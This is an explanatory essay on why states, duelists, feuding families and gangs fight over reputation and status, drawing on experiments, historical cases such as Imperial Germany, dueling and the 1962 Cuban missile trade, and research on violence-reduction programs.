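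Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo do not claim that every fight for reputation is worthwhile. Thomas Schelling wrote that the loss of 30,000 American lives in Korea was "undoubtedly worth it" because of what it taught Soviet leaders. In their 2016 essay, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo called a loss on that scale exorbitant for a country that no longer faced an adversary comparable to the Soviet Union.

### Paying for a reputation in the laboratory

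Historical data can't show what would have happened if a country had made the opposite choice, but an experiment can come closer. For *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, Tingley and Walter (2011) had Princeton students play a version of the chain-store game for money. Each defender faced either four or eight challengers in turn, and each challenger could see how the defender had responded to earlier ones.

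One-third of defenders were "committed" types, who earned more by fighting than by yielding. The rest were "uncommitted" and earned 160 points for yielding, 70 for fighting and 300 when a challenger stayed out. Fighting therefore earned them 90 points less than yielding, while deterring one later challenge earned them 140 more than yielding to it.

Fighting early paid off for uncommitted defenders. Those who fought the first challenger earned less in that round but more in later ones, because challengers were much more likely to enter if they had seen a defender back down. The students weren't simply fighting for fun, since uncommitted defenders chose to fight only 8% of the time when other students played a single round with no future challengers to impress.

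Many players still misjudged when to fight. According to the model, uncommitted defenders with eight challengers ahead should always fight the first three, and those challengers should stay out. But most of these defenders yielded to the first challenger. Nearly half of the uncommitted defenders never tried to build a reputation. Some said afterward that they took the 160 points because it was the larger immediate payment. Defenders facing eight challengers were also no more willing to fight at the start than those facing four, although the longer game gave them more to gain.

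Other defenders kept fighting for too long. Fighting the second-to-last challenger is worthwhile only if it raises the last one's chance of staying out by more than 64 percentage points. Many defenders fought at that stage anyway. Tingley and Walter suggest that late mistakes reduced their payoffs only slightly and were therefore hard to notice, and that some players may have enjoyed looking strong.

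The experiment shows that a reputation for resolve can be worth fighting for when everyone sees the same record and knows how many challenges remain. Governments have neither advantage. In the experiment, a fight also always cost 90 points and never left a defender less able or willing to fight again.

### When fighting makes a country look weaker

Schwartz (2022), in *Dovish Reputation Theory*, argues that fighting can damage the reputation it is meant to protect. He reasons that a costly war makes the public and leaders less willing to fight another, and that foreign governments notice this war-weariness and lower their estimate of the country's resolve.

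Schwartz tested the argument with survey experiments on the public and on members of the British Parliament, statistics on party manifestos and militarized disputes, and case studies of the First World War and the first Iraq war. He found that backing down damages a country's reputation, all else being equal, which agrees with Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo. But visible war-weariness also damaged it, and the damage could equal or outweigh the benefit of not backing down. Schwartz (2026) announced in March that the *Journal of Politics* had accepted his paper on the subject.

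In the border-post example, suppose a long fight leaves the state visibly exhausted, so rivals challenge it in 55% of later disputes instead of the 50% that would have followed a retreat. The state loses 30 in the fight, gains a post worth 5, and later loses another 5 to the extra challenges, so it ends up 30 worse off than if it had yielded.

The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Reluctance to Back Down Is No Reason to Fight* (2026), an account of research that the foundation helped fund, gives four conditions that make war-weariness more likely:

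- The aim is to change another country's government and not just to restrain its aggression.
- The country has few direct security interests at stake.
- The war costs many lives or a lot of money.
- The war ends in defeat.

The second condition is a particular problem for anyone who fights for reputation. Leaders appeal to credibility most when the stake itself is small, and the public is likely to tire of those wars soonest. Congress's decision to cut off covert aid in Angola after Vietnam was a sign of such weariness.

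The war with Iran may be another test. Nadia Schadlow, who was deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, said soon after the war began that it would greatly strengthen American deterrence. The foundation's article, published in March, noted that polls already showed relatively strong American opposition to the war. By November, Schmitt (2026) judged in *The Iran War* that the United States had won nearly every military engagement but was losing the war. If so, at least one of the conditions for war-weariness is likely to apply, but it is too early to know what other governments will conclude.

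### What one state gains and others lose

A fight can be a good investment for one state and still be a net loss for everyone combined. Suppose the rival in the border-post example also loses 30, and fighting lowers the chance of later challenges to 20%, which prevents three on average. The state then has a net gain of 5.

If each of those challenges would have led to a fight costing both sides 10, preventing them saves 60 in total, which only equals what the two sides spent on the first fight. If rivals would instead have taken something worth 10 each time without fighting, deterrence simply leaves it with its present owner, and the two sides have spent 60 on the first fight for no joint gain.

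A deterred challenger may also turn to an easier target. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo measured how often others challenged particular countries, not whether standing firm reduced the number of disputes worldwide. The United States' higher rate of victory under Southern presidents also came at its opponents' expense. When both sides have a reputation to protect, their gains can cancel out while the fight lasts longer, as in the war of attrition model.

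### When fighting is most likely to pay

Fighting for a reputation for resolve has the best chance of repaying a state under these conditions:

- **It expects many more challenges.** Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think reputation is most valuable to countries such as the United States, which have commitments in many regions and can't station enough forces in all of them at once.
- **Later disputes will resemble this one.** Standing firm over territory should do more to prevent the next territorial challenge than to prevent a quarrel over something else.
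- **Rivals can see the fight and are unsure how the state will behave.** If they are already convinced of its resolve, another fight adds little.
- **It can win quickly and cheaply.** A long or losing war may leave the public unwilling to fight again.
- **It will still have enough forces for more serious threats.** Otherwise it may gain a reputation for resolve while losing the power to act on it.
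- **It has no cheaper way to show resolve.** Goldfien, Joseph and McManus (2023), in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, argue that leaders' choices at home may affect their reputations abroad as much as their past foreign policy does. Reagan's firing of the air traffic controllers is an example.

In 1965 the United States met the first of these conditions, since it had allies around the world and expected further Soviet and Chinese challenges. But its officials' forecasts gave little reason to expect a quick or easy victory in Vietnam.

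## How does fighting for status differ from fighting for reputation?

A state that wants a higher rank may have reason to attack a neighbor that is leaving it alone, while a state that wants to deter challengers has little reason to do so. Suppose a region has five states. State A has the second-strongest army but ranks fourth in how much the other states defer to it. B ranks last and keeps raiding A's border. C ranks second because of victories two generations ago, but it has let its army decay and has no quarrel with A. A can fight only one war.

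If A wants a reputation for resolve, it should fight B, because other possible raiders will then expect A to answer raids with force. They would learn little about that from an attack on C, which would also tie up troops A needs on the border. If A wants status, it should attack C. A already ranks above B, so beating B would leave it in fourth place. Beating C could lift A to second, which would push at least one other state down.

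All five states could have a reputation for resolve at once, but only one can rank second. A can deter B by convincing B alone, but it ranks second only if every state in the region believes that it does and knows that the others believe it too. Barry O'Neill points out that nobody can have high status in a group without the group knowing it. His review of *Fighting for Status*, a 2017 book by the political scientist Jonathan Renshon, appears in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23* (Levy, Barnhart and colleagues, 2019).

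Secret deals are less useful in a fight for status than in a fight for reputation. A leader worried about his reputation may accept a secret concession, but a rival who wants status gains nothing from one. Yin (2017) argues more generally that diplomacy is ineffective when actors fight for status.

Leaders often voice both motives at once. On 24 July 1914 Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Sazonov, told his fellow ministers that if Russia failed to protect Serbia, it would have to "take second place among the Powers". Renshon thinks Russia's leaders saw the crisis mostly as a matter of status, but Jack Levy and William Mulligan concluded that these leaders feared losing their reputation for resolve, their influence in the Balkans and the balance of power. In his report to the tsar the next day, Sazonov wrote little about status and much about stopping Austria from dominating the Balkans.

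### Ranking below one's strength

In the *Introduction* (2017) to his book, Renshon argues that states compete for rank within a "status community", the group of states they see as their competitors. Mongolia, for example, doesn't compete with the United Kingdom. A state has a status deficit when the others rank it lower than it believes it deserves. Renshon expects states with a deficit to start more conflicts, because governments seldom revise their beliefs about who ranks where. To change those beliefs, a state needs a public, dramatic event that is hard to misread, such as a war.

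His main example is Germany between 1897 and 1911. Its power had grown quickly, and its leaders felt that Britain and France were refusing to treat it as a world power. In 1905 and 1911 Germany risked war over Morocco, which it did not want to acquire, to force the other powers to take account of it. At one point, its leaders wanted any concessions from Britain and France to be public. The crises pushed Britain and France closer together, which a government concerned mainly with deterrence would have tried to avoid. But Levy notes that Germany gave up its costly naval race with Britain in 1911–12, so there was a limit to what it would do for status.

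### Measuring rank by embassies

Nobody can observe rank directly, so earlier researchers counted the diplomats each state received from abroad. Renshon uses the same kind of records but gives more weight to diplomats from high-ranking states, so one from the United States counts for more than one from Togo. He calculates the weights with PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages. PageRank starts by giving every state the same score. It then passes each state's score on to the countries where that state has diplomats, and repeats this step until the scores stop changing.

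Another algorithm sorts states into communities according to who exchanges diplomats with whom. Within each community, Renshon compares a state's status rank with its rank in material capabilities, such as military strength. He uses the capabilities rank as a stand-in for the status rank the state thinks it deserves. A state ranked second in capabilities and fourth in status would have a deficit of two places.

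Robert Trager, another of the reviewers, doubts that this measure always works. For 1817 it ranks Bavaria first in the world and England fifth, even though England had just helped defeat Napoleon. It also ranks Prussia fifth among the German states and leaves Austria out of the community of great powers, although everyone at the time considered it a great power. Renshon accepts that the algorithm puts some states in the wrong community. Part of the problem is that it assigns each state to only one community a year, so it misses states that want to join a group that hasn't accepted them. Trager thinks a better algorithm might well strengthen the results.

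### Do states with a deficit start more conflicts?

After controlling for other factors, Renshon reports that states with a status deficit were "overwhelmingly more likely" than satisfied ones to start conflicts, from minor disputes to wars. A state's deficit within its own community predicted conflict better than its deficit in a worldwide ranking. The reviewers' accounts of his results are more mixed.

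| States or period | Link between status deficits and starting conflicts |
|---|---|
| Small states | Found for both disputes and wars |
| Major powers | No apparent effect on disputes in the main analysis |
| Before the First World War | None |
| Periods after the First World War | Robust |

The missing effect before 1914 is puzzling because historians usually consider those years the great age of concern for prestige, and Renshon's German case comes from the same period. He argues in his book that the effect of status deficits did not change significantly over time, which could still be true if the early estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from the later ones. He did not address the puzzle in his reply to the reviewers.

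Trager also questions whether status drives the result. If a state's power grows while its diplomatic ties stay the same, its status deficit grows automatically. Its new strength, rather than the deficit, might make it aggressive, as predicted by power transition theory, which holds that major wars are most likely when a rising state catches up with the dominant one. Renshon's statistics don't separate the two explanations.

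A similar problem weakens the evidence that states choose opponents for the rank that victory brings. Renshon found that states with a status deficit tend to pick militarily weaker opponents of higher status, as A would if it attacked C. Trager reads the figures as showing that these states pick opponents of roughly equal status, while satisfied states attack those of lower status. Either way, Trager points out, a state with a deficit is by definition strong for its rank, so even opponents picked at random would tend to look weak and high-ranking beside it.

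### Leaders in a losing game

In *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (2015), Renshon tested whether the fear of losing status makes people persist in a losing fight. He recruited 77 senior officials and military officers from a Harvard program and 64 Boston-area adults who resembled them in traits such as age and education. One group wrote about something that could happen at work to lower their standing among colleagues. Others wrote about gaining status or about a typical day.

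Everyone then played the "Island Game". Each player began with half an island and 100 soldiers worth 10 cents each. On each turn he could stop and keep the money his remaining soldiers were worth, or send up to 15 of them to try to take more land. Capturing the whole island would have paid $200, but Renshon had set up the game so that players steadily lost ground and nobody won, which made stopping early the sensible choice.

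People who had written about losing status used more soldiers on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect depended on how much power they had in their own lives, which Renshon measured by how many people they had managed and how powerful they felt. After writing about a loss of status, people with little power wasted more money than average, and powerful people wasted less. Among those who had written about a typical day, power made no difference.

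Renshon concludes that power protects people from the effects of a threat to their status. He controlled for several personal characteristics, but he couldn't assign power at random as he did the essays. Powerful people may, for example, have had more practice at abandoning failed projects. The essays also concerned the players' own standing at work, while the theory is about the rank of countries. To connect the two, Renshon relies on research showing that people feel a threat to their group much as they feel a threat to themselves.

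Kathleen Powers, who also reviewed the book, wondered why its later chapters didn't use these results. If power protects leaders, weak states should react most strongly to a status deficit. Renshon agreed that he had missed the connection and noted that his data do show a stronger link between deficits and war among small states.

The players may not have been calculating at all. In his book, Renshon presents fighting for status as a strategy and rejects older theories that attributed it to frustration. But in his doctoral dissertation, also titled *Fighting for Status*, Renshon (2012) found that negative emotions were a key reason why fears about status led to poor decisions.

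### Humiliation and attacks on third parties

Joslyn Barnhart, who also took part in the roundtable, gives anger a larger role. She argues that states are especially likely to compete for status after a public humiliation or an act of disrespect. In a 2017 article, she examined why a humiliated state may attack a weaker third party. The attack lets the state act like a great power again with less risk than taking revenge, though it can't undo the original defeat.

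France's behavior after its defeat by Prussia in 1870–71 fits this argument. Germany took Alsace and much of Lorraine, and France was too weak to take them back. In 1881 France made Tunisia a protectorate, and the French politician Léon Gambetta wrote that France was resuming its rank as a great power. The conquest did nothing to deter Germany, whose chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, had encouraged it to distract the French from their lost provinces. It also angered Italy, which had wanted Tunisia and allied with Germany the following year. The conquest looks like a mistake if its purpose was deterrence, but it gave French leaders some of the status they wanted.

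### When the ranking is unclear

In Renshon's theory, conflict over status starts when a state thinks its rank is too low. William Wohlforth argued in 2009 that it starts when the ranking is unclear. If one state is far ahead in everything, the others have little to gain by disputing its position. But if several are close, or one has the best army and another the best navy, each can sincerely claim to be first, and a war may settle the matter. Wohlforth therefore expects more wars over status when there are several great powers than when there are one or two.

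In both Wohlforth's argument and the models of reputation, opponents fight because they are uncertain about each other. But a defender in those models wants to resolve or exploit doubt about whether it will fight, while Wohlforth's great powers fight over who should defer to whom, which they could disagree about even if they were certain of each other's resolve.

### Does winning raise a state's rank?

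Renshon (2016), in *Status Deficits and War*, found that states that start and win conflicts gain status over the next five and ten years. In his book, he adds that winners gain status even if they were the target, and that the gain appears whether he compares them with losers, states that drew, or states that stayed out.

Starting a conflict raised a state's status almost as much as starting and winning one. Barnhart suggests that the two may be hard to separate because dissatisfied states pick fights they can easily win. Alternatively, a state that starts a fight may be showing others what rank it expects and how much it will sacrifice for it. Renshon found this second explanation compelling for Germany in Morocco, where no fighting took place. A third possibility is that governments may send more diplomats to a state that has become dangerous because they need to watch it, even if they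 defer to it no more than before.

Japan's rise shows that winning a war may not be enough to gain status. Japan fought China in 1894–95 mainly over Korea, and partly out of economic and security worries, but Levy and Andrew Greve argue that its main goal was to get the Europeans to recognize it as a great power. Japan won, and within days Russia, Germany and France made it give back territory it had gained on the Chinese mainland. Western powers began to raise their diplomatic missions in Tokyo to full embassies in 1905, after Japan had also beaten Russia.

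In E-IR's *Why Nations Fight*, Richard Ned Lebow describes his study of 94 wars since 1648 that involved great powers or states trying to become great powers. He counts standing as a main or secondary motive in 62 of them, security in 19, revenge in 11 and material gain in 8. Renshon agrees that status matters but considers estimates of this kind exaggerated. Lebow also argues that since 1945 successful wars have stopped raising a country's standing, and can lower it if the United Nations has not approved them. He gives the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example.

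Renshon found that victory brought status in every period he studied. He and Lebow may disagree partly because they use different evidence. Lebow cites opinion polls in which people around the world say which countries are a good influence, while Renshon looks at where governments send diplomats. A war can make a country less popular and still make other governments take more account of it.

### Rising without a war

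States have also sought status in ways that involve no fighting. In Renshon's data, joining international organizations was associated with a higher status rank, particularly from 1961 to 2001. Acquiring nuclear weapons was also associated with a higher rank. Some governments buy aircraft carriers without a clear military need for them. O'Neill suspects that prestige explains the nuclear-powered torpedo and cruise missile that Vladimir Putin announced in 2018, since Russia could already destroy the United States in a nuclear war.

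A state that can't win under the existing ranking can try to compete on something else. Deborah Larson and Alexei Shevchenko interpret Mikhail Gorbachev's foreign policy in the late 1980s as an attempt to make the Soviet Union, which was falling behind economically, a leader in disarmament and cooperation. Norway has sought status through humanitarian work, and Lebow notes that Canada and Japan regularly did well in global polls without relying on military power. If rivals care about different rankings, one can rise without pushing the other down.

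Because a community grants status, its members can offer it to a dissatisfied state. Hans Morgenthau called such offers "status bribes". A reputation for resolve is harder to give away, since a state usually has to earn it by standing firm. In 1998 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, admitted Russia and became the G8, partly to recognize it as a leading power. Russia remained concerned about its rank. In 2012 Putin reportedly declined to attend the G8 summit at Camp David because the other leaders were going on to a NATO summit he wasn't invited to.

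## Why do duels, feuds and gangs turn small insults into killings?

Individuals also kill each other over things that matter little in themselves. In the mid-1990s, 20,000 to 25,000 Americans died in homicides each year. Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues, in *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (1996), report that about half of the killings with a known cause seemed to result from an argument or other conflict, sometimes over a small sum of money or an offensive remark. Such quarrels are easier to study than wars because there are far more of them and researchers can stage mild ones in a laboratory.

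### Why an insult is a test

Suppose a herder keeps 60 sheep a day's ride from the nearest sheriff. A neighbor could drive them off in one night. The neighbor can insult the herder at the market to get some idea of whether he would come after a thief with a gun. If the herder lets the insult pass, everyone there may conclude that he would put up with theft too. If he hits back, he protects his sheep. The insult itself does him almost no harm, so in the deterrence test *v* is close to zero and *d* makes up nearly all the value of fighting.

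Uskul, Cross and colleagues (2019) review research on "cultures of honor", in which people use force if necessary to keep others' respect. They write that these cultures developed where thieves could easily steal a person's livelihood and the law was weak. Herding regions often fit this description, since a thief can drive off animals but not a field. In studies of four East African tribes, herders were more aggressive and self-reliant than farmers from the same tribe.

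Once a community expects men to answer insults, the custom can persist long after theft of livestock has stopped being a threat. People may gossip about a man who doesn't answer an insult, or shun him, so he may find the custom hard to ignore even if he privately thinks it foolish. His children grow up hearing "What will other people think of you?", and some of them come to value honor for its own sake and believe that a man should fight whatever the consequences.

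Psychologists contrast these communities with "dignity cultures", where people leave punishment to the state and believe that an insult can't take away a person's worth.

### The herding thesis

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen used this argument to explain why the American South has long been more violent than the North. Many white Southerners descend from herders, including the Scots-Irish, who came from the lawless fringes of Britain, while the North's settlers were mostly farmers. The Southern frontier had few sheriffs, so the herders' readiness to fight remained useful there.

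White men in the South have killed more often than those in the North in arguments and other conflicts, but not during robberies or burglaries. In surveys, Southern white men were more likely to approve of violence in self-defense or in answer to an insult, but not of violence in general. For *Field Experiments Examining the Culture of Honor*, Nisbett and Cohen sent employers letters from a fictitious job applicant who had killed someone in a conflict over honor. Companies in the South and West replied more sympathetically than those in the North.

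Later research gives the thesis mixed support. *A History of Violence* (Grosjean, 2014) found more homicides today, especially by white offenders, in places where more Scots-Irish had settled. The link held only in the South and in other places where institutions had historically been weak, so the settlers' culture alone doesn't seem to explain the killings. *Herding, Armed Conflict, and a Culture of Honor* (Cao, Enke and colleagues, 2021) found that herders' descendants around the world have more conflicts, including more that begin as retaliation. But Chu, Rivera and Loftin (2000) reexamined homicides in the rural South and could not confirm Nisbett's claim that white men killed more often in herding areas than in farming areas.

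### Insulting students in a hallway

In their 1996 experiments, Cohen and colleagues tested whether Southerners and Northerners react differently to the same insult. The participants were white male students at the University of Michigan. As some of them walked down a narrow hallway, a man working for the researchers bumped them with his shoulder and called them an "asshole". The others walked through undisturbed.

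In the first experiment, 83 students then wrote an ending to a story in which a man repeatedly makes a pass at another man's fiancée. In the second, the researchers tested the saliva of 173 students for cortisol, which rises with stress, and testosterone, which is linked to aggression and dominance.

| Result | Southern, not insulted | Southern, insulted | Northern, not insulted | Northern, insulted |
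|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the story a violent ending | 20% | 75% | 55% | 41% |
| Average rise in cortisol | 42% | 79% | 39% | 33% |
| Average rise in testosterone | 4% | 12% | 4% | 6% |

The third experiment, with 148 students, included a game of chicken. A 6-foot-3, 250-pound man walked toward each student down the middle of a hallway with room for only one of them. Southerners who had been insulted waited until he was 37 inches away to step aside, compared with 108 inches for Southerners who had not. The insult made little difference to Northerners.

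Witnesses to the insult generally made no difference to how people reacted, although the researchers had expected stronger reactions when others were watching. The main exception was that Southerners insulted in front of a witness guessed that the witness now thought them less manly. They cared about their reputation, but they behaved much the same when nobody had seen the insult. This fits an ingrained standard of honor better than a calculation about what others would think.

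Replication Index's *Social Psychology Textbook audiT* (2019) criticizes the way a textbook co-written by Nisbett presents these results. The hormone differences only just reached statistical significance, and the evidence that insulted Southerners looked angrier was weak. Several other measures showed no effect, including a test of how strong an electric shock students would agree to take. The blog's author considered the chicken game result the only clear one and knew of no attempt to repeat the experiments.

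In a similar study on Dutch trains, *A bumpy train ride*, IJzerman, van Dijk and Gallucci had a man bump into and insult half of 42 male travelers. Those who believed more strongly in honor became angrier and less afraid. This finding supports part of the theory, but the study compared individuals rather than regions and measured feelings rather than violence.

### Dueling as a costly screen

European aristocrats fought duels from about 1500 to 1900, and duels remained common in the American South until the Civil War. *Lethality and deterrence in affairs of honor* (Ahn, Shea and Sandford, 2023) identified 56 US senators who took part in at least one affair of honor, about a fifth of all senators from states that tolerated dueling.

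Allen and Reed (2006) argue in *The Duel of Honor* that duels screened men for public office. Patrons needed officeholders they could trust, and trust depended on connections and a good name, which outsiders could not easily observe. A man who had invested heavily in these had more to lose by refusing a challenge, so his willingness to duel was evidence that he had them.

A duel can separate gentlemen from pretenders only if the danger is moderate. Suppose a gentleman's standing is worth 100 to him, a pretender's is worth 20, and each values his life at 700. A 1 in 14 chance of death is an expected loss of 50, so the gentleman accepts the challenge and the pretender declines. If the chance is 1 in 5, the expected loss is 140 and both decline. If it is 1 in 100, the expected loss is 7 and both accept, so the duel doesn't distinguish them.

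In *The Deadliest of Games*, Kingston and Wright (2010) argue that Southern planters dueled to protect their access to credit. Planters borrowed heavily from people who knew them, and many of these lenders could demand repayment at short notice. A public accusation of lying could ruin a planter by making his lenders all demand their money at once. Risking his life to answer the accusation showed them that he could still be trusted to repay.

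Ahn and colleagues found little support for either explanation in the Southern record. They found no duel that led to an appointment, and no sign that duels commonly followed unpaid debts. In their sample of newspaper reports from the early 1860s, just over a third of the duels with a known cause came from political disputes and only about 6% from financial ones. But Kingston and Wright could still be right, since a political insult might also frighten a man's lenders.

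Ahn and colleagues propose that the threat of a duel discouraged slander. In their model, two rivals compete for public esteem, and each can gain by smearing the other. A duel cancels part of the damage, so the more a man suffers from smears, the more reason he has to issue a challenge. His rival foresees this and holds back. As in the chain-store model, the threat can have most of its effect without any fighting. However, much of the evidence that dueling kept public life civil comes from Southern gentlemen who approved of dueling.

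Estimates of how often duelists died vary widely.

| Duels | Reported death rate |
|---|---|
| Ireland, 18th century, pistols | 5.6% |
| American duels, by an 1836 estimate | about 7% |
| US senators who came under fire | 3 of 41, or about 7% |
| German pistol duels | about 20% |
| Duels reported in 31 newspapers | 23.9% |
| Ireland, 18th century, swords | 39.4% |

Newspapers were more likely to report a duel if someone died, so the death rate based on their reports is probably too high. Kingston and Wright guess that a duelist had only about a 50% chance of survival, which would make pistols deadlier than Irish swords. Lower death rates are more believable for American pistol duels, because gentlemen used short, smooth-barreled flintlocks that often misfired, even though more accurate guns were available.

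### Why dueling ended

In the North, dueling largely disappeared after Vice President Aaron Burr killed Alexander Hamilton in 1804. The duel ruined Burr's reputation there, though people in Nashville celebrated him. Ridicule also helped end the custom, because a duel couldn't restore anyone's honor if people laughed at both duelists. In 1872 the New York Times sarcastically suggested that men planning three duels in New Orleans should stage them together to entertain a visiting grand duke.

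Southern dueling collapsed around the time of the Civil War. Ahn and colleagues counted at least five duels involving senators in every decade from 1800 to 1860, but none in the 1860s. They attribute the decline mainly to stronger government and better courts. Jensen and Ramey (2020), in *Going postal*, support this explanation with data on 19th-century American states. They used the density of federal post offices to measure government capacity and found that greater density predicted fewer duels.

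Bans on dueling alone had done little, because juries usually acquitted duelists. Kentucky instead made its officials swear that they had not fought a duel with deadly weapons, an oath they must still take. A politician who fights a duel to protect his career therefore puts it at risk.

Killing over honor continued after dueling ended, but without some of dueling's useful limits. A challenge had given friends time to arrange an apology, and both men could honorably stop after one shot each. Humanities' *Honorable Hotbloods* (2008) describes a fight without such rules, in which two rival officers met by chance in a Kentucky hotel in 1900 and opened fire at once. One of them died, along with four bystanders.

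### Feuds and gangs

In a feud, a man's relatives share his quarrel. If a man kills a member of another family, the victim's relatives may take revenge on any man in the killer's family. This threat can keep the peace, since it gives relatives good reason to restrain a hothead. But a family's threat of revenge deters outsiders only if they believe the family will stand together, so a family whose unity is in doubt has an extra reason to fight.

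The sociologist Roger Gould studied feuding in nineteenth-century Corsica, partly through court records. In *Collision of Wills* (2003), he argued that violence is most likely when two people disagree about which of them ranks higher. Two neighbors of similar standing are therefore more likely to fight over who gives way than a landowner and his servant. Gould found that Corsicans killed each other more often during political upheavals, even in private disputes, and he attributed this to the upheavals unsettling local rankings. Wohlforth makes a similar argument about great powers.

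Street gangs can also turn one person's quarrel into a group's. The sociologist Elijah Anderson, who studied poor neighborhoods in Philadelphia, described a "code of the street" among young people who did not trust the police to protect them. They treated respect as protection, and a stare or a bump could count as a challenge. Carolyn and Richard Block found that only about 3% of gang-related killings in Chicago from 1987 to 1990 involved drugs.

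For *Murder by Structure* (2009), Andrew Papachristos used police records to map which Chicago gangs killed members of which others. He found that gangs traded killings in lasting patterns. A killing can make the victim's whole gang look weak, so a member who had no part in the original quarrel may retaliate. Other gangs are watching, so the violence can spread to them and outlive the people who started it. In a later study of Chicago and Boston, Papachristos and his co-authors found that gangs were more likely to attack each other if their territories touched or if they had fought before.

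### Killing out of fear

A violent reputation can also get a man killed, because someone who expects him to shoot has a reason to shoot first. The economists Brendan O'Flaherty and Rajiv Sethi built a model of homicide around this fear.

In a simplified example, two men have quarreled, and each must decide whether to shoot. One man in a hundred would shoot regardless. For the rest, the harm they would suffer from killing, such as guilt or prison, is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Waiting and getting shot is a harm of 80 on the same scale. One of these men therefore shoots if his harm from killing is less than 80 multiplied by the chance that the other man will shoot.

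If that chance is 1%, men whose cost is below 0.8 will shoot out of fear, which raises the chance to 1.8%. This frightens more men, and the chance keeps rising until it settles at 4.8%. By then, almost four-fifths of the shooters are men who would have preferred to leave each other alone.

| Situation | Chance that each man shoots |
|---|---|
| Original example | 4.8% |
| Less deadly weapons (a man who gets shot loses 50, not 80) | 2.0% |
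| Surer punishment (killing costs everyone 20 more) | 1.0% |

Surer punishment works so well here because each man knows that it also restrains his opponent.

O'Flaherty and Sethi applied their model to Newark, New Jersey, where the murder rate doubled between 2000 and 2006 while the national rate barely changed. Most of the increase came from shootings becoming deadlier, not more frequent. They thought the rise began because the arrest rate collapsed, the police force shrank and fewer people were in prison, and that fear then amplified it.

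### Reputations that make violence rarer

Established criminal organizations often need less violence than street gangs, because a group that everyone believes can punish cheats seldom has to do it. In *Disorganized Crime* (1983), a study of illegal gambling and loansharking in New York, the economist Peter Reuter argued that the Mafia's reputation let it settle disputes between criminals who could not go to court, usually without hurting anyone. Diego Gambetta, in *The Sicilian Mafia* (1993), described protection as the Mafia's main product and a fearsome reputation as its most valuable asset.

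Blattman, Duncan, Lessing and Tobón write that criminal groups provide order and settle disputes for millions of people, sometimes more than the state does. The peace lasts only as long as people agree on who is strongest. After the United States arrested Ismael Zambada, a leader of Mexico's Sinaloa Cartel, in July 2024, rival factions of the cartel began a war that killed well over a thousand people in its first year.

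### What breaks the cycle

People have less need for a violent reputation if a government can protect them. In *Native-Settler Violence and Weak Institutions on the American Frontier*, Allen, Anderson and Diao (2026) gathered records of violence between settlers and more than 200 Native American tribes. Small groups of settlers in counties with almost no government drove most of the conflicts, and the deaths stopped once state institutions arrived.

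When a government arrives may affect violence for generations. *Once upon a time in the Wild West*, from the Aix-Marseille School of Economics, describes research on more than 17,500 mineral discoveries in the United States. Discoveries led to more homicide, which persisted to the present, but only where miners arrived before the government did. In northern Albania, communist rulers suppressed blood feuds for decades, but families resumed them after the regime fell in the early 1990s. The custom had survived, and the state was no longer strong enough to prevent the feuds.

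Police can also use a gang's shared responsibility to prevent killings. In 1996 officials in Boston began warning gangs that if any member killed someone, the police would pursue the whole group for every offense they could find. This gave members a reason to restrain each other and an excuse not to take revenge. Anthony Braga and colleagues estimated that the program reduced youth homicides by 63%. Later evaluations in other cities usually found reductions in crime too, but the more rigorous ones found smaller effects.

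Other programs try to change the habit of hitting back. In Chicago, the Becoming a Man program taught teenage boys to slow down and consider whether a situation called for a fight. Automatic retaliation may protect a boy on the street but get him into trouble at school. In randomized trials that Sara Heller and colleagues published in 2017, the program cut arrests for violent crime by 45–50% while it ran, but showed little sign of a lasting effect on arrests.

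Results for men already involved in serious violence are less clear. In 2024 Monica Bhatt and colleagues reported on a trial of about 2,500 Chicago men at high risk of shooting someone or being shot. The program offered half of them 18 months of paid work and therapy. It did not clearly reduce serious violence overall. Men in the program had far fewer arrests for shootings and homicides, but the difference could have been due to chance.

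## What lets both sides stop without losing face?

Duelists had friends who could arrange an apology before anyone fired, and custom let both men stop with honor after one shot each. Governments at war have no such custom, but they have found other ways to save face. They can hide a concession, leave it unclear who conceded, or give outsiders a reason to see the concession as something other than weakness. They can also concede at the same time, or for a reason that won't apply to their next dispute.

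### The secret trade of 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove them. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, implied in a letter that he would do so if the United States pledged not to invade Cuba. The next morning he also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey, a NATO ally. Later that day an air defense crew in Cuba shot down an American spy plane and killed its pilot.

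Kennedy already wanted to remove the Jupiters, but trading them under threat would have looked to his allies like giving in to blackmail. To avoid this, he sent Khrushchev a formal letter that accepted the first offer and left out Turkey, and sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, show both steps.

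In his cable to Moscow that night, Dobrynin reported that when he asked about Turkey, Robert Kennedy said the president saw no insurmountable difficulty and would need four to five months to remove the missiles. "The greatest difficulty for the president is the public discussion," Kennedy said, because announcing the decision now would tear NATO apart. Kennedy wanted an answer the next day but called this a request, not an ultimatum. According to McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy also had instructions to warn that any Soviet reference to the promise would cancel it.

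Khrushchev announced the withdrawal from Cuba by radio on 28 October. He then sent a private letter that mentioned the promise about Turkey, trying to get it in writing. Robert Kennedy gave the letter back. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) quotes him explaining that such a document "could cause irreparable harm to my political career". The Jupiters left Turkey the following April.

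The two leaders could agree to a secret trade because they had different people to satisfy. Kennedy was worried about NATO governments and American voters, who would not see the trade. Khrushchev needed something to tell his colleagues in the Soviet leadership, and he could tell them in private. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, later said that the president had understood this.

The trade may not be what ended the crisis. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali found from Soviet records that when Dobrynin's report arrived, Khrushchev had already told his colleagues they must retreat. The promise may only have made the retreat easier to accept.

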